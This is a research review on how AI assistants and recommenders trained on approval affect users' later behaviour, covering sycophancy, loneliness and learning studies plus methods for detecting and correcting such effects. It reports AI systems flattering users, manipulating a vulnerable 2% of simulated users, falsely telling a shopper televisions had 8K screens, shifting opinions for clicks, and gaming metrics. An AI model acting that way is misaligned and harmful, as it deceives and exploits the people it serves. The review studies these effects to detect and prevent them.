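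These results suggest that people do not soon tire of flattery. Participants in the sycophantic group kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other groups did, and they felt better afterwards. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with satisfaction over three weeks might still end up with a sycophantic assistant. It is unknown whether people would still favour such an assistant after months or years.

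### Advice that people follow

Sycophancy could matter more if people act on assistants' advice, and many do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The model also gave the hobby group some suggestions, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

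People followed advice on serious matters almost as readily as advice on small ones, and more than 60% said they had acted on suggestions that would be costly or hard to reverse. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Following advice does not always show excessive trust, since most of this advice was probably sensible. A filter for harmful replies, which experts had helped to build, caught about one reply in a thousand. People also appear to notice poor reasoning. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified.

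The advice did not make people measurably happier. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference disappeared within three weeks. A system rewarded for how people feel at the end of a conversation would therefore learn to favour small talk for a short-lived benefit. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* to argue for an optional mode trained for long-term well-being.

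Luettgau and colleagues can't say whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone in the study talked to the model. They also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. And a single conversation is a weak test of what might happen to someone who asks an assistant for guidance every day. The study provided some reassurance about serious harm. Symptoms of anxiety or depression worsened in 6% to 8% of people, but the rate was about the same whatever they had discussed.

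### Two weeks without an assistant

Most people use assistants for practical tasks, and those uses could affect their social lives even if the assistant never flatters them. To study this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US, 84.4% of whom used it most often for productivity. Between May and July 2026, they asked a random half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked for messages sent from other devices.

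The 14-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also reported more in-person contact and more social support. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, while time spent working did not differ between the groups.

Some people had apparently been asking an assistant for help they would otherwise have sought from another person. In written comments, 7.7% of the 14-day group described turning instead to friends, family or colleagues for things like recipes or ideas at work, and 18.8% said they had looked for more contact in general. But 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 8.8% described mixed or negative changes.

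This looks partly like an incentive effect. A person who expects a quick answer from an assistant has less reason to ring her sister, and that reason returns when the assistant is gone. But expectations alone would not explain why the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after the experiment, when its members could use the assistant again. They may have formed new habits or revived old friendships. They also reported using AI less than the other group, although the usage records that some of them shared did not show a significant difference.

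The result is less certain than the headline suggests. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found, so the estimate is imprecise. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for 14 days received a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for a day. In the one-day group, 74.3% finished, compared with 85.9% in the 14-day group, though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. They also selected people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to ChatGPT.

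Neither mood nor broader well-being improved during the fortnight or afterwards. A planner would conclude that assistants make no difference if it measured well-being by mood, but that they do slight harm if it measured loneliness.

The experiment also tests the use of assistants, not how developers trained them. An assistant rewarded only for correct answers would replace the same call to a sister, and might replace more such calls if its answers were better. Training on approval could add to this effect by making assistants more pleasant to use, but the experiment cannot measure that.

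### Loneliness and attachment

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but that doesn't show that chatbots are the cause. *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may have had more time or need for it.

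In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues did not find that the heaviest users gained most from stopping, as would be expected if each extra hour with an assistant made people lonelier. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming heavy use. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, which might mean that habits built up over months matter more than hours per day. However, both measures were self-reported.

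According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), Stanford researchers analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to artificial characters. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. Among people with few friends and relatives to rely on, intense use was associated with lower well-being. One of the researchers said that many people feel more lonely when they engage with AI, but the reported results are correlations and can't show that chatbots cause loneliness. Someone who has just lost a partner might be unhappy, see few people and talk to a chatbot every evening, without the chatbot having caused the unhappiness or isolation.

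In short-term experiments, however, *AI companions reduce loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that conversations with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness, including over a week of daily use. This is compatible with harm over a longer period. The Stanford researchers compare chatbots to junk food, which relieves hunger for a while but provides little nourishment. If they are right, loneliness scores taken after each conversation would keep showing a benefit while the person's social life got worse. No randomised experiment has yet followed people for long enough to test whether early relief is followed by later harm.

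In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model tried to form a bond with people. They used steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken one trait, to compare models that sought or avoided relationships to different degrees. People talked to the models in 20 daily sessions, about either emotional or political subjects. The effects depended on both the strength of the adjustment and the length of exposure. Zhao and colleagues group this study with others that found limited evidence of any change in psychological well-being.

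Claims about dependence are also hard to interpret because researchers use the word for different things, such as an intention to ask again or a score on a questionnaire about emotional reliance. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* considered both attachment and addiction to chatbots unproven. The deactivation experiment offers weak evidence against addiction. Among people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% gave up assistants completely for two weeks, but the researchers paid them and had selected people who were willing to stop.

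### Practice scores and exam scores

Loss of skill is easier to measure than dependence, because researchers can test people without the assistant. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with one of two assistants based on GPT-4, or with no assistant. One assistant worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave hints that teachers had helped design and avoided giving away the answer. Everyone then took an exam without help.

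| Group | Practice score, compared with no assistant | Exam score, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Assistant that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Students with the ordinary assistant often asked it for the answer, so they got the exercises right without learning how to do them. Training on practice scores would reward both assistants. Students' opinions would not have revealed the problem, because those who had used the ordinary assistant didn't think they had done worse in the exam. Students who had received hints thought they had done better, although they had not.

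The hints avoided the harm, which is good evidence that loss of skill depends on how the AI is designed. But they did not improve exam scores, despite the very large gain during practice. The experiment covered only a few practice sessions in one subject, so it can't show whether students would have adapted over a year, for example by learning to ask for explanations after seeing their exam results.

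Neither assistant's behaviour came from training on these students' approval, but the result shows how such training could go wrong. A tired student may well prefer getting the answer over getting a hint. If she gives the answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains on that rating, the training will favour the ordinary assistant over the one that protected students' exam scores.

### Joining the two links

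A single experiment could test both links by training two versions of a model that differ only in the weight on approval, then following the people who use them. The experiments described here all varied something other than the training objective.

| Study | What the researchers varied at random | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether replies agreed or criticised | One session |
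| Luettgau and colleagues | The topic and the model's instructions | One conversation, with a follow-up after 2 to 3 weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructions to agree, stay neutral or challenge | Three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | How strongly the model sought a relationship | 20 daily sessions |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the kind of conversation | Four weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | How long people gave up assistants | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later |
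| Bastani and colleagues | Access to an assistant, and whether it gave hints | Practice sessions, then an exam |

The live conversations in the study by Cheng and colleagues provide the closest, though partial, link between approval training and people's later behaviour. The researchers checked that their sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so participants experienced a realistic amount of agreement. This check does not show what caused the agreement in the commercial models.

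Two companies have had real users try models trained partly on approval. Meta ran live tests comparing models trained with different weights on heart reactions, and OpenAI tried its update on a small group of users before launch. Both companies looked mainly at ratings and use, so they could learn whether people liked the model, but not whether those people later apologised less or saw less of their friends.

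Training on approval may produce more or less sycophancy than a written instruction does, so it would be a mistake to treat them as equal when estimating the combined effect. Training could have a smaller effect because companies combine approval with other rewards that limit sycophancy. It could have a larger effect on some people because a trained model can learn whom agreement works on, whereas an instruction to agree applies to everyone. In one case, a model learned to single out the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users.

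## How neglected and exploited effects are detected

A developer can look for a system's effects on people's later behaviour before training the system, during simulation, and once real people are using it. The first two kinds of check need few resources and harm nobody, but they depend on the developer's assumptions about how people respond. Tests on real people need fewer assumptions but can take months.

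### Drawing the incentives before training

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision problem. One node stands for the system's decision, another for the score it receives, and the rest for other relevant factors. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe when it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what a system could gain by influencing.

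In one example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks, using a model of the user's opinions based on their original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To test whether the system could have an incentive to control something, the developer looks for a path of arrows in a causal diagram that leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score. One path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the recommender may gain by changing what the user thinks. No such path runs through the user's original opinions, because the posts come too late to change them.

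Formally, a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some possible decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the score and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the system observes. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what the score would be if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it, while the system's actual decision still had all its other effects.

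Suppose, with invented figures, that political posts get clicks from 30% of users who have their original opinions, but from 50% once the posts have shifted those opinions. Apolitical posts get clicks from 35% and don't shift opinions. To get the most clicks, the recommender should show political posts, for a click rate of 50%. If users saw the same posts but kept their original opinions, as they would with apolitical posts, the rate would be 30%. The 20-point difference comes from changing users' opinions, and without it the recommender would have chosen apolitical posts.

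Everitt and colleagues prove that if no such path exists, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. If a path exists, some set of numbers produces an incentive, but the real numbers may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A path is therefore a reason to investigate further.

The same diagram can reveal neglected effects. If posts affect how much time a user spends with friends, but no arrow leads from that time to clicks, the recommender has no incentive to change or protect it. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that removing an incentive to change preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them.

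A developer who forgets an arrow may be falsely reassured. In the helping example, people decide whether to prepare before the planner helps, so a diagram of a single act of help has no arrow from help to preparation. But people respond to the rule they expect the planner to follow. The framework also allows the decision in the diagram to be the choice of a whole rule, in which case a path runs from the rule through preparation to the total. Everitt and colleagues also note that these diagrams do not easily represent causal relationships that change over time.

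An incentive may have no effect on what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the training method would tend to learn it, and pursued if the system does it. Their unit test for hidden incentives checks whether a training method reveals one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes these incentives from intention, which concerns a system's reasons for choosing its policy.

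### Simulated people who respond, and others who don't

A developer with a policy and a simulator can run the policy twice, once on simulated people who change in response to it and once on simulated people who keep behaving as they did before. In the helping example, the second group always prepares. The difference between the two totals is the effect the developer would miss by assuming that people never change.

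| Policy | Total if people never change | Total if people respond | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Help with probability 0.7 | 6.94 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Help with probability 0.75 | 6.95 | 4.75 | −2.2 |
| Always help | 7.0 | 5 | −2.0 |

The difference is specific to a policy rather than a general property of the people, so a developer who checks only the 0.7 rule would find nothing wrong. Nearby policies are worth testing too, especially if the system will keep learning.

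A positive difference means that the policy scores better because people change. The difference would be positive for a planner whose help gets people back to work, but also for the system that converts Bob to conspiracy theories. Over ten steps, that system scores 800 if Bob can change and −1,000 if he can't. The comparison shows that the score depends on changing Bob, but the developer still has to judge whether the change is good for Bob.

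The developer can also train one copy of the system on each kind of simulated person and compare what the copies do. If only the copy trained on changeable people shows Bob conspiracy theories, they were worth showing because he can change.

Simulations contain only the responses that someone built in or a model learned from data. Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate chatbot users. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and that simulated lives become less realistic over longer periods. Simulated users can also reproduce stereotypes and are unlikely to reveal kinds of harm absent from their training data.

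Simulations can be more realistic when they start from real records. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) builds simulated conversations from the chat histories of 22 volunteers. It uses them to test whether an assistant with a memory adjusts its support as someone recovers from a crisis, without putting anyone through one. But 22 volunteers can't represent all users, and the simulator still has to generate each person's reactions to replies they never received.

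### What a short trial misses

Suppose the planner guarantees help to a random group of real people and gives a comparison group none. A trial that ends before people adjust shows a gain of 0.2 per person, although the long-run effect is a loss of 1.8.

Companies usually rely on short trials. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical trial lasts between three days and three months. Most participants thought effects rarely change direction later. Netflix reviewed 200 of its trials and found that in 95% of them, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results. Microsoft said it couldn't find a single trial in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

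The exceptions include changes to the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group | Higher activity by most measures after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
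| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

These exceptions resemble the clickbait problem, so a developer who trains a system on approval shouldn't be very reassured by the overall rate. The evidence for that rate is also limited. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies tend to stop trials with very large effects early. The results Sigerson and colleagues collect mostly concern activity and revenue, so people could keep using a service for years while it made them worse off, and none of these trials would record a reversal.

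### Separating what people learned from what they receive

A longer trial gives people time to change their behaviour, but that change is hard to separate from the system's immediate effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, faced this problem at Google when they studied whether people who see many poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. The immediate effect of showing more adverts was much larger than the learned effect, and it varied with the seasons and with other changes to the search engine.

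A trial can detect lasting effects by including a post-period, in which both groups receive the same treatment. Any remaining difference between them then comes from what they experienced earlier. A pre-period, in which both groups also receive the same treatment, shows whether the groups were alike to begin with.

A post-period gives no results until the trial ends, which can take months. Google therefore gave the new treatment each day to a fresh random set of people who normally received the old one, and compared them with people who had received the new treatment all along. Both groups saw the same adverts that day, so a difference in their behaviour reflected the treatments they had received before.

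Both designs can be applied to the helping example, with the comparison group never receiving help:

| Group | Help they get now | Help they expected when deciding whether to prepare | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | None | None | 6.8 |
| Fresh people each round | Certain | None | 7.0 |
| Same people throughout | Certain | Certain | 5 |
| Same people, when help stops without warning | None | Certain | 4 |

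The fresh group does 0.2 better than the comparison group, which is the immediate effect of help. People who have had help throughout do 2.0 worse than the fresh group, which is the effect of what they learned. Adding these effects gives the long-run loss of 1.8.

In a post-period without help, the formerly helped group would average 4 in the first round, 2.8 below the comparison group. But if the planner announced the change in time, people would start preparing again and the difference would disappear. A post-period can miss an incentive effect that ends when expectations change. It is better at detecting lasting influence, such as a lost skill or a new habit. Zhao and colleagues used a similar design when they measured loneliness two weeks after everyone in their experiment could use assistants again.

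In each of ten trials at Google, people's willingness to click on adverts moved towards a new level, and the quality of the adverts they had seen determined how far it moved. In response, Google roughly halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years. This is good evidence that these trial designs can detect slow changes in behaviour. But the trials usually ran for about three months, and the researchers tracked browser cookies, which people can delete.

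### Long holdouts

A holdout group keeps the old version of a service, sometimes for years, while everyone else gets the new one. Facebook similarly kept a group without some of the quality rules, although that group had a degraded version of the service. Holdouts can reveal effects that take a long time to appear, without requiring a theory of how people change.

A two-year holdout, which keeps some users on the old version of a system, is expensive because engineers have to maintain that version. Those users also go without improvements. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies therefore usually reserve dedicated holdouts for their most important changes. The new version usually changes during the two years, so the result reflects a series of updates and can't easily be traced to any one of them. If the system learns from data on both groups, the groups influence each other. Separating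 the data avoids this, but then the system in the trial may differ from the one the company would launch.

Follow-up surveys can also miss harm because people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) answered, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study adjusted statistically for dropout, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the 743 people who didn't reply. If the people most harmed were the least likely to answer, the survey could understate the harm.

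A company with a holdout can at least count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who quit. If it averages only the remaining users, driving away the 20 unhappiest users would look like an improvement. The company still has to contact people who have left to measure their well-being, because their activity records stop.

### Randomising whole communities

Trials that assign individuals at random can miss incentive effects completely when people respond to what they know the system does. Suppose half the people in a town are guaranteed help and the other half get none, but nobody learns which group they are in until they need help. Everyone then expects a 50% chance of help, which is below the 70% threshold at which people stop preparing, so everyone prepares. The helped half averages 7.0 and the other half 6.8, so the trial shows a gain of 0.2 however long it runs.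 If the planner then guarantees help to the whole town, people stop preparing and the average drops to 5.

A larger trial can be even more misleading. If 80% of people are in the helped group, everyone expects an 80% chance of help and nobody prepares. The helped group averages 5 and the unhelped group 4, so help appears to produce a gain of 1, even though abolishing it would raise the overall average to 6.8.

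The planner can avoid this by randomising whole towns. Some towns guarantee help to everyone and the others give none, so people's expectations match the policy where they live. The comparison is then 5 against 6.8, which gives the correct loss of 1.8. Randomising whole towns matters less if people know from the start which group they are in, because they then respond to their own treatment.

Community trials also capture how people outside the service react. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that assigning users at random can't show how advertisers or publishers respond to a change. For an assistant, these people might include classmates who start using it because everyone else does, or friends whom users call less often.

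Randomising communities rather than individuals requires many more people. The usual formula multiplies the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people per community and $\rho$ measures how much more alike people are within a community than across communities. With 1,000 people per town and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, a trial needs about 11 times as many people. News must also have time to spread within each town without reaching the others. If people know the trial will end in a year, they may keep preparing, so the result could still be too favourable.

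### Predicting the long run from early results

A surrogate index lets a developer estimate a long-term effect without waiting for it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes $S$ into a prediction of the long-term outcome $Y$, using earlier data in which both are known:

$$\text{index}(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

The developer then runs a short trial and compares the average index in the two groups. The method assumes that once the short-term outcomes $S$ are known, the treatment $W$ gives no further information about the long-term outcome $Y$ ($Y \perp W \mid S$). This requires the treatment to work entirely through the outcomes in the index. The link between early and later outcomes must also be the same in the trial as in the earlier data.

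These assumptions can be reasonable. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment rates over the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate was more precise, with standard errors 35% smaller.

In the helping example, the index could badly mispredict long-run outcomes. In data from before help was available, people who were doing well had usually prepared, and would probably prepare again. Help makes people better off in the first round but leads them to stop preparing later, so the same early score no longer predicts the same long-run outcome. The index would predict better if it included the share of people who still prepare, provided the trial lasts long enough for that share to change.

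Optimising a surrogate can break its link to the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose that in past trials, every ten extra users who came back on day 7 meant five extra users on day 60, because both numbers rose when people found the service useful. A system trained to raise the day-7 number might learn to send everyone a reminder that morning. If ten extra people open the app and close it again, the index predicts five more users on day 60, but there may be none. A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues a similar example and called it "metric gaming". Checking the index against past trials won't reveal the problem if none of those trials used reminders this way.

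*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows that, if its assumptions hold, the best policy for the index is also the best for the long-term outcome. For choosing a policy, it is enough to meet the weaker condition that the treatment's effect on the index has the same sign as its long-term effect for every type of person. In the helping example, an index based on first-round totals violates even this condition, because the early and long-run effects of help have opposite signs.

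AI systems also keep acting after the trial ends, so part of their long-term effect can't work through early outcomes. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) found very little work on predicting the long-term value of policies that take new kinds of action. Sigerson and colleagues say that in practice it is often hard to do better than using the short-term version of the outcome. They also cite a 21-month advertising trial at Pandora, a music service, in which methods based on non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. A developer needs at least a few long trials to find out whether an index works.

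### Checking against a second measure

A developer can compare the training score with a measure that training didn't use. In the helping example, a planner might be trained on how well people do, without subtracting the burden that helping them places on others. As people stop preparing, the planner's score rises from 7.8 to 9, while the total after subtracting that burden falls from 7.0 to 5. The developer can see from the second measure that something is wrong without understanding what the planner has learned.

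An assistant might be trained on users' approval and checked with a second measure, such as an exam users take without help or a survey about their friendships a month later. Kirk and colleagues found a difference between immediate and later measures in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Models that sought a relationship improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than models that avoided one, though the benefit shrank over the 20 sessions. A system trained on mood after each conversation would therefore have learned to seek relationships, even though standard questionnaires before and after the month showed no lasting benefit for loneliness, social connection, anxiety and depression, or general well-being.

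A second measure is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Scores on two satisfaction surveys can both rise when people lower their expectations. Anderson and colleagues recommend following up with people days or weeks later, using established questionnaires alongside outcomes specific to the decision they had discussed. Estimating such outcomes from people's messages would be cheaper, but people may feel hopeless without mentioning it, and Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates only weak approximations.

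The measure also has to stay out of training and selection. If a company uses loneliness scores to choose between finished models, it is optimising those scores and may select a model that changes how people answer. It would then need another measure to check for that. OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update had this weakness because it used some of the same ratings as training.

### Looking for harm in small groups

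Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, as in the experiment where a model learned to manipulate only the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users. Suppose a system lowers well-being by one point on a ten-point scale for 2% of people and doesn't affect the rest. The overall average falls by 0.02. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a random sample of 1,000 people measures the average to within about 0.12, which is too imprecise to detect the fall. The sample includes only about 20 vulnerable people, so it measures their average only to within about 0.9. To measure the harm more precisely, the developer has to recruit extra people from that group.

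Detecting these effects requires knowing which group to look at, which can be hard because a model can use clues that nobody has recorded, such as a phrase that lonely people tend to use. Developers can give the model pairs of conversations that differ only in what they reveal about the user and compare its replies. They can also look for what the people whose scores fell most have in common. But if a developer tests 40 groups at the usual 5% threshold, about two will look harmed by chance, so any suspicious result needs to be checked on new people.

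Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing which groups of people a model affirms, challenges or refuses, and repeating the comparison after each major update. This can show that a model treats people differently, but it can't show whether the difference harmed them, because some people may need more encouragement than others.

### Testing assistants over many sessions

Most tests of assistants are too short to show people changing. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether chatbots follow rules for healthy social interaction, using conversations of at most five turns in its main tests, and acknowledges that it can't capture long-term patterns. It also continued 90 conversations with a simulated user for three more exchanges and found that a violation in the first reply predicted later ones. Short tests can therefore identify some badly behaved models, but they can't show how those models affect people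 over months.

Mitchell and colleagues give an example of what a single session may not show. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, while someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in serious trouble. The two sets of messages could be equally long, so a test that ignores dates would treat them alike.

Researchers have begun running longer trials with real people, including the three-week study of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues and the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that a study should last at least four weeks to detect changes that don't follow a straight line. Four weeks may still be too short to detect the effects of losing touch with a friend or getting out of practice at a skill. Participants in these trials also use an assistant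 on a schedule and know that researchers are reading their conversations, so they may behave differently from ordinary users.

Records of ordinary use avoid those problems and can cover years, but they can't establish cause on their own, because people also change jobs, move house and fall ill. AI companies hold most of these records, and outside researchers largely depend on users who donate their chats.

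## Changing the objective, the horizon or the commitment

A developer who finds that a system neglects or exploits its effects on people can change what the training objective rewards, how long a period it covers, or how free the operator is to alter the system later. Most proposed remedies reduce either the neglect or the exploitation, and several make the other worse.

### Longer and shorter horizons

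A long horizon rewards a recommender for avoiding clickbait, but also for changing its users' tastes to ones that are easier to serve. Shortening the horizon weakens the incentive to change tastes, but brings back the clickbait.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon. Carroll and colleagues cite work that recommends myopic training to prevent influence, work that finds incentives to influence people within a single step, and a talk about YouTube suggesting that longer horizons can remove some such incentives. They reconcile these views by noting that the horizon matters in several ways. A longer one lets a system learn slow kinds of influence. If it takes 20 videos to change someone's mind, training that looks only ten steps ahead can't teach a recommender to do it, unless an outer selection process looks further. A longer horizon also lets later gains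 make up for an early loss, as they did when the system converted Bob. But it counts later losses too, so some kinds of influence stop being worthwhile.

Short horizons can therefore also create incentives for influence. Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating such an incentive if every best policy changes how a person's judgments develop, compared with doing nothing. Clickbait meets this definition at a horizon of one step, because the best policy leaves the reader disillusioned. The change itself can also increase a one-step system's reward if it happens fast enough. In the earlier example of political posts, users' opinions shifted before they decided whether to click, so the extra clicks counted towards the same step.

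Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon may not remove every incentive for influence, so a developer has to choose the horizon for each use. A planner that divides a common pool does badly without a long horizon and has little scope to change what people value. An assistant that advises people about their lives has far more scope to do so, which makes a long horizon riskier. In the helping example, no choice of horizon solves the problem, because people decide whether to prepare before the planner acts.

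### Rating advice after seeing the result

Another approach is to keep asking people for ratings, but later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that people who rate advice straight away have to predict how it will turn out. The adviser can influence that prediction. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after a conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $EU(s, z)$ how well things turn out on average. The two ways of rating can then be written as

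$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[EU(s, z)\right].$$

$b$ is what the user believes about the world, and $P$ is what a separate model of the world predicts. A chatbot can raise the value under $b$ by persuading the user that a television has a feature it lacks, but it can't raise the value under $P$ that way if the world model is never given the conversation.

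Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who chooses one of three products or none. The world model then reveals whether the product meets the shopper's requirement, and a simulated evaluator compares the chatbot's service with an alternative only after that. They trained small Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons for each task. They measured the real result as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 gets 0.8.

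With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real result fell below zero. One model told a shopper who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. Both satisfaction and the real result rose when the ratings were given in hindsight.

The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people, half with each model:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
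|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better model. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters when a chatbot knows things its users don't. But the researchers assigned participants their requirements and used chatbot replies written in advance. A missing feature is also easy to reveal in a simulation, unlike the effect of a year's advice on a marriage. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations.

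The method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. A shopper who needs an 8K screen still needs one after the purchase, but Alice's assistant changes what she wants from her diet. If a simulation showed the outcome to Alice a year later, when she is satisfied, she would rate the assistant highly. Rating in hindsight corrects false expectations, but it can also reward a system for changing the user's preferences.

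### An optional mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would remain, since immediate approval is a reasonable target for summarising a document or fixing code. In the new mode, users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

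One example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once. After weeks of such answers, the person may have put off looking honestly at the situation, even though no single reply deserved a bad rating.

Training on such outcomes is hard because they arrive late and rarely. Someone who receives 20 replies a day gets about 600 in a month, and a survey at the end gives one score for all of them. Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to get more feedback. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective, though researchers would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes. A company could also train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its opening.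 The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by how much people later regretted them.

A prediction can supply frequent rewards without changing the goal. If $\Phi(s)$ is the predicted outcome at a point in the conversation, a developer can add the following reward after each reply:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A reply that improves the outlook earns a bonus, and a later reply that worsens it loses that bonus. Over a whole conversation, these bonuses and losses cancel, apart from a starting value that no reply can affect, so the best policy stays the same. The formula helps a system learn which replies mattered, but the developer still has to choose the right final outcome.

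Deciding who makes that choice is harder. Anderson and colleagues use a broad idea of well-being that includes how people function and how their lives go, without committing to one philosophical doctrine. But a company that trains on an established questionnaire, such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale, in practice adopts that questionnaire's definition of well-being, including its omissions. Training would also encourage the report effects that economists worry about when governments target happiness.

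They take the charge of paternalism seriously and propose giving users choice, openness and the right to overrule the assistant. They admit that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to examine both. They respond to privacy concerns by saying companies should collect little data, and only from people who agree.

These safeguards are sensible, but they limit what the mode can do. People who enjoy flattery may never choose the mode. In the experiment where people tried three assistants, over half chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Because users can overrule the assistant, Alice can also cancel her request for healthy food just when she had wanted it enforced. The proposal comes from a position paper that did not train a model, so its effect on people's lives is unknown.

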